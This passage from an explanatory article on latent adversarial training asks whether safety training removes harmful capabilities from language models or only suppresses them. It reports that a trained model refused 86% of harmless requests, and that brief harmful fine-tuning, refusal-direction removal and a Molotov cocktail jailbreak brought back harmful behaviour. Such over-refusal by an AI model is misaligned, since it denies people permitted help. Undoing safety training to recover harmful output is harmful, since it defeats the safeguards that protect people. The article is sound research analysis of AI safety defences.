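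Llama-3.2-1B at first looked more like a case of removal. No edit raised the LAT model's harmfulness above 0.004, although the model also refused 86% of harmless requests. But after the group fine-tuned it on harmful examples for only 100 steps, its harmfulness rose to 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the original model after the same fine-tuning. None of the seven defences did much better on this test, including the group's own, which reached 0.72.

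These LAT models may have been poor examples of the method. Brugere's group used published default settings for every defence, and left LAT out of a later search for better settings because of training problems. On Qwen2.5-7B, a grader judged 87% of the LAT model's replies coherent, compared with 99% for the original, which suggests a poor configuration. ReFAT, which trains against removal of the refusal direction, did worse than no defence on that attack (0.64 against 0.46), although it had done well in its inventors' tests. The results are therefore weak evidence for ranking the defences, but they do show that LAT can make a model refuse reliably while leaving the harmful behaviour recoverable.

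### What would confirm removal

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the removal hypothesis, and they leave the study of mechanisms to later work. Their evidence is behavioural: LAT-trained models resist attacks that weren't in their training data. Removal would explain this, but so would better suppression, since a refusal that holds under many perturbations would also hold under many new prompts. The Molotov cocktail jailbreak shows that at least some of the behaviour remained. In the unlearning experiments, brief fine-tuning restored about as many points with LAT as without it.

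A changed representation of refusal, like the one Abbas's group found, doesn't show whether the harmful behaviour was removed or only suppressed. Training could change how a model decides to refuse without affecting its ability to answer. To confirm removal, researchers would have to identify the components that produce a harmful answer before training, show that they no longer do so afterwards, and check that the model can't easily rebuild them or produce the answer another way.

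The last check needs a baseline, because enough fine-tuning can teach a model almost anything. The natural baseline is a model that never learned the material, such as the filtered models from O'Brien's group, which resisted fine-tuning far longer than models given circuit breakers and LAT. Such a baseline is harder to build for refusal, because a model can learn to write harmful instructions from chemistry textbooks and ordinary recipes.
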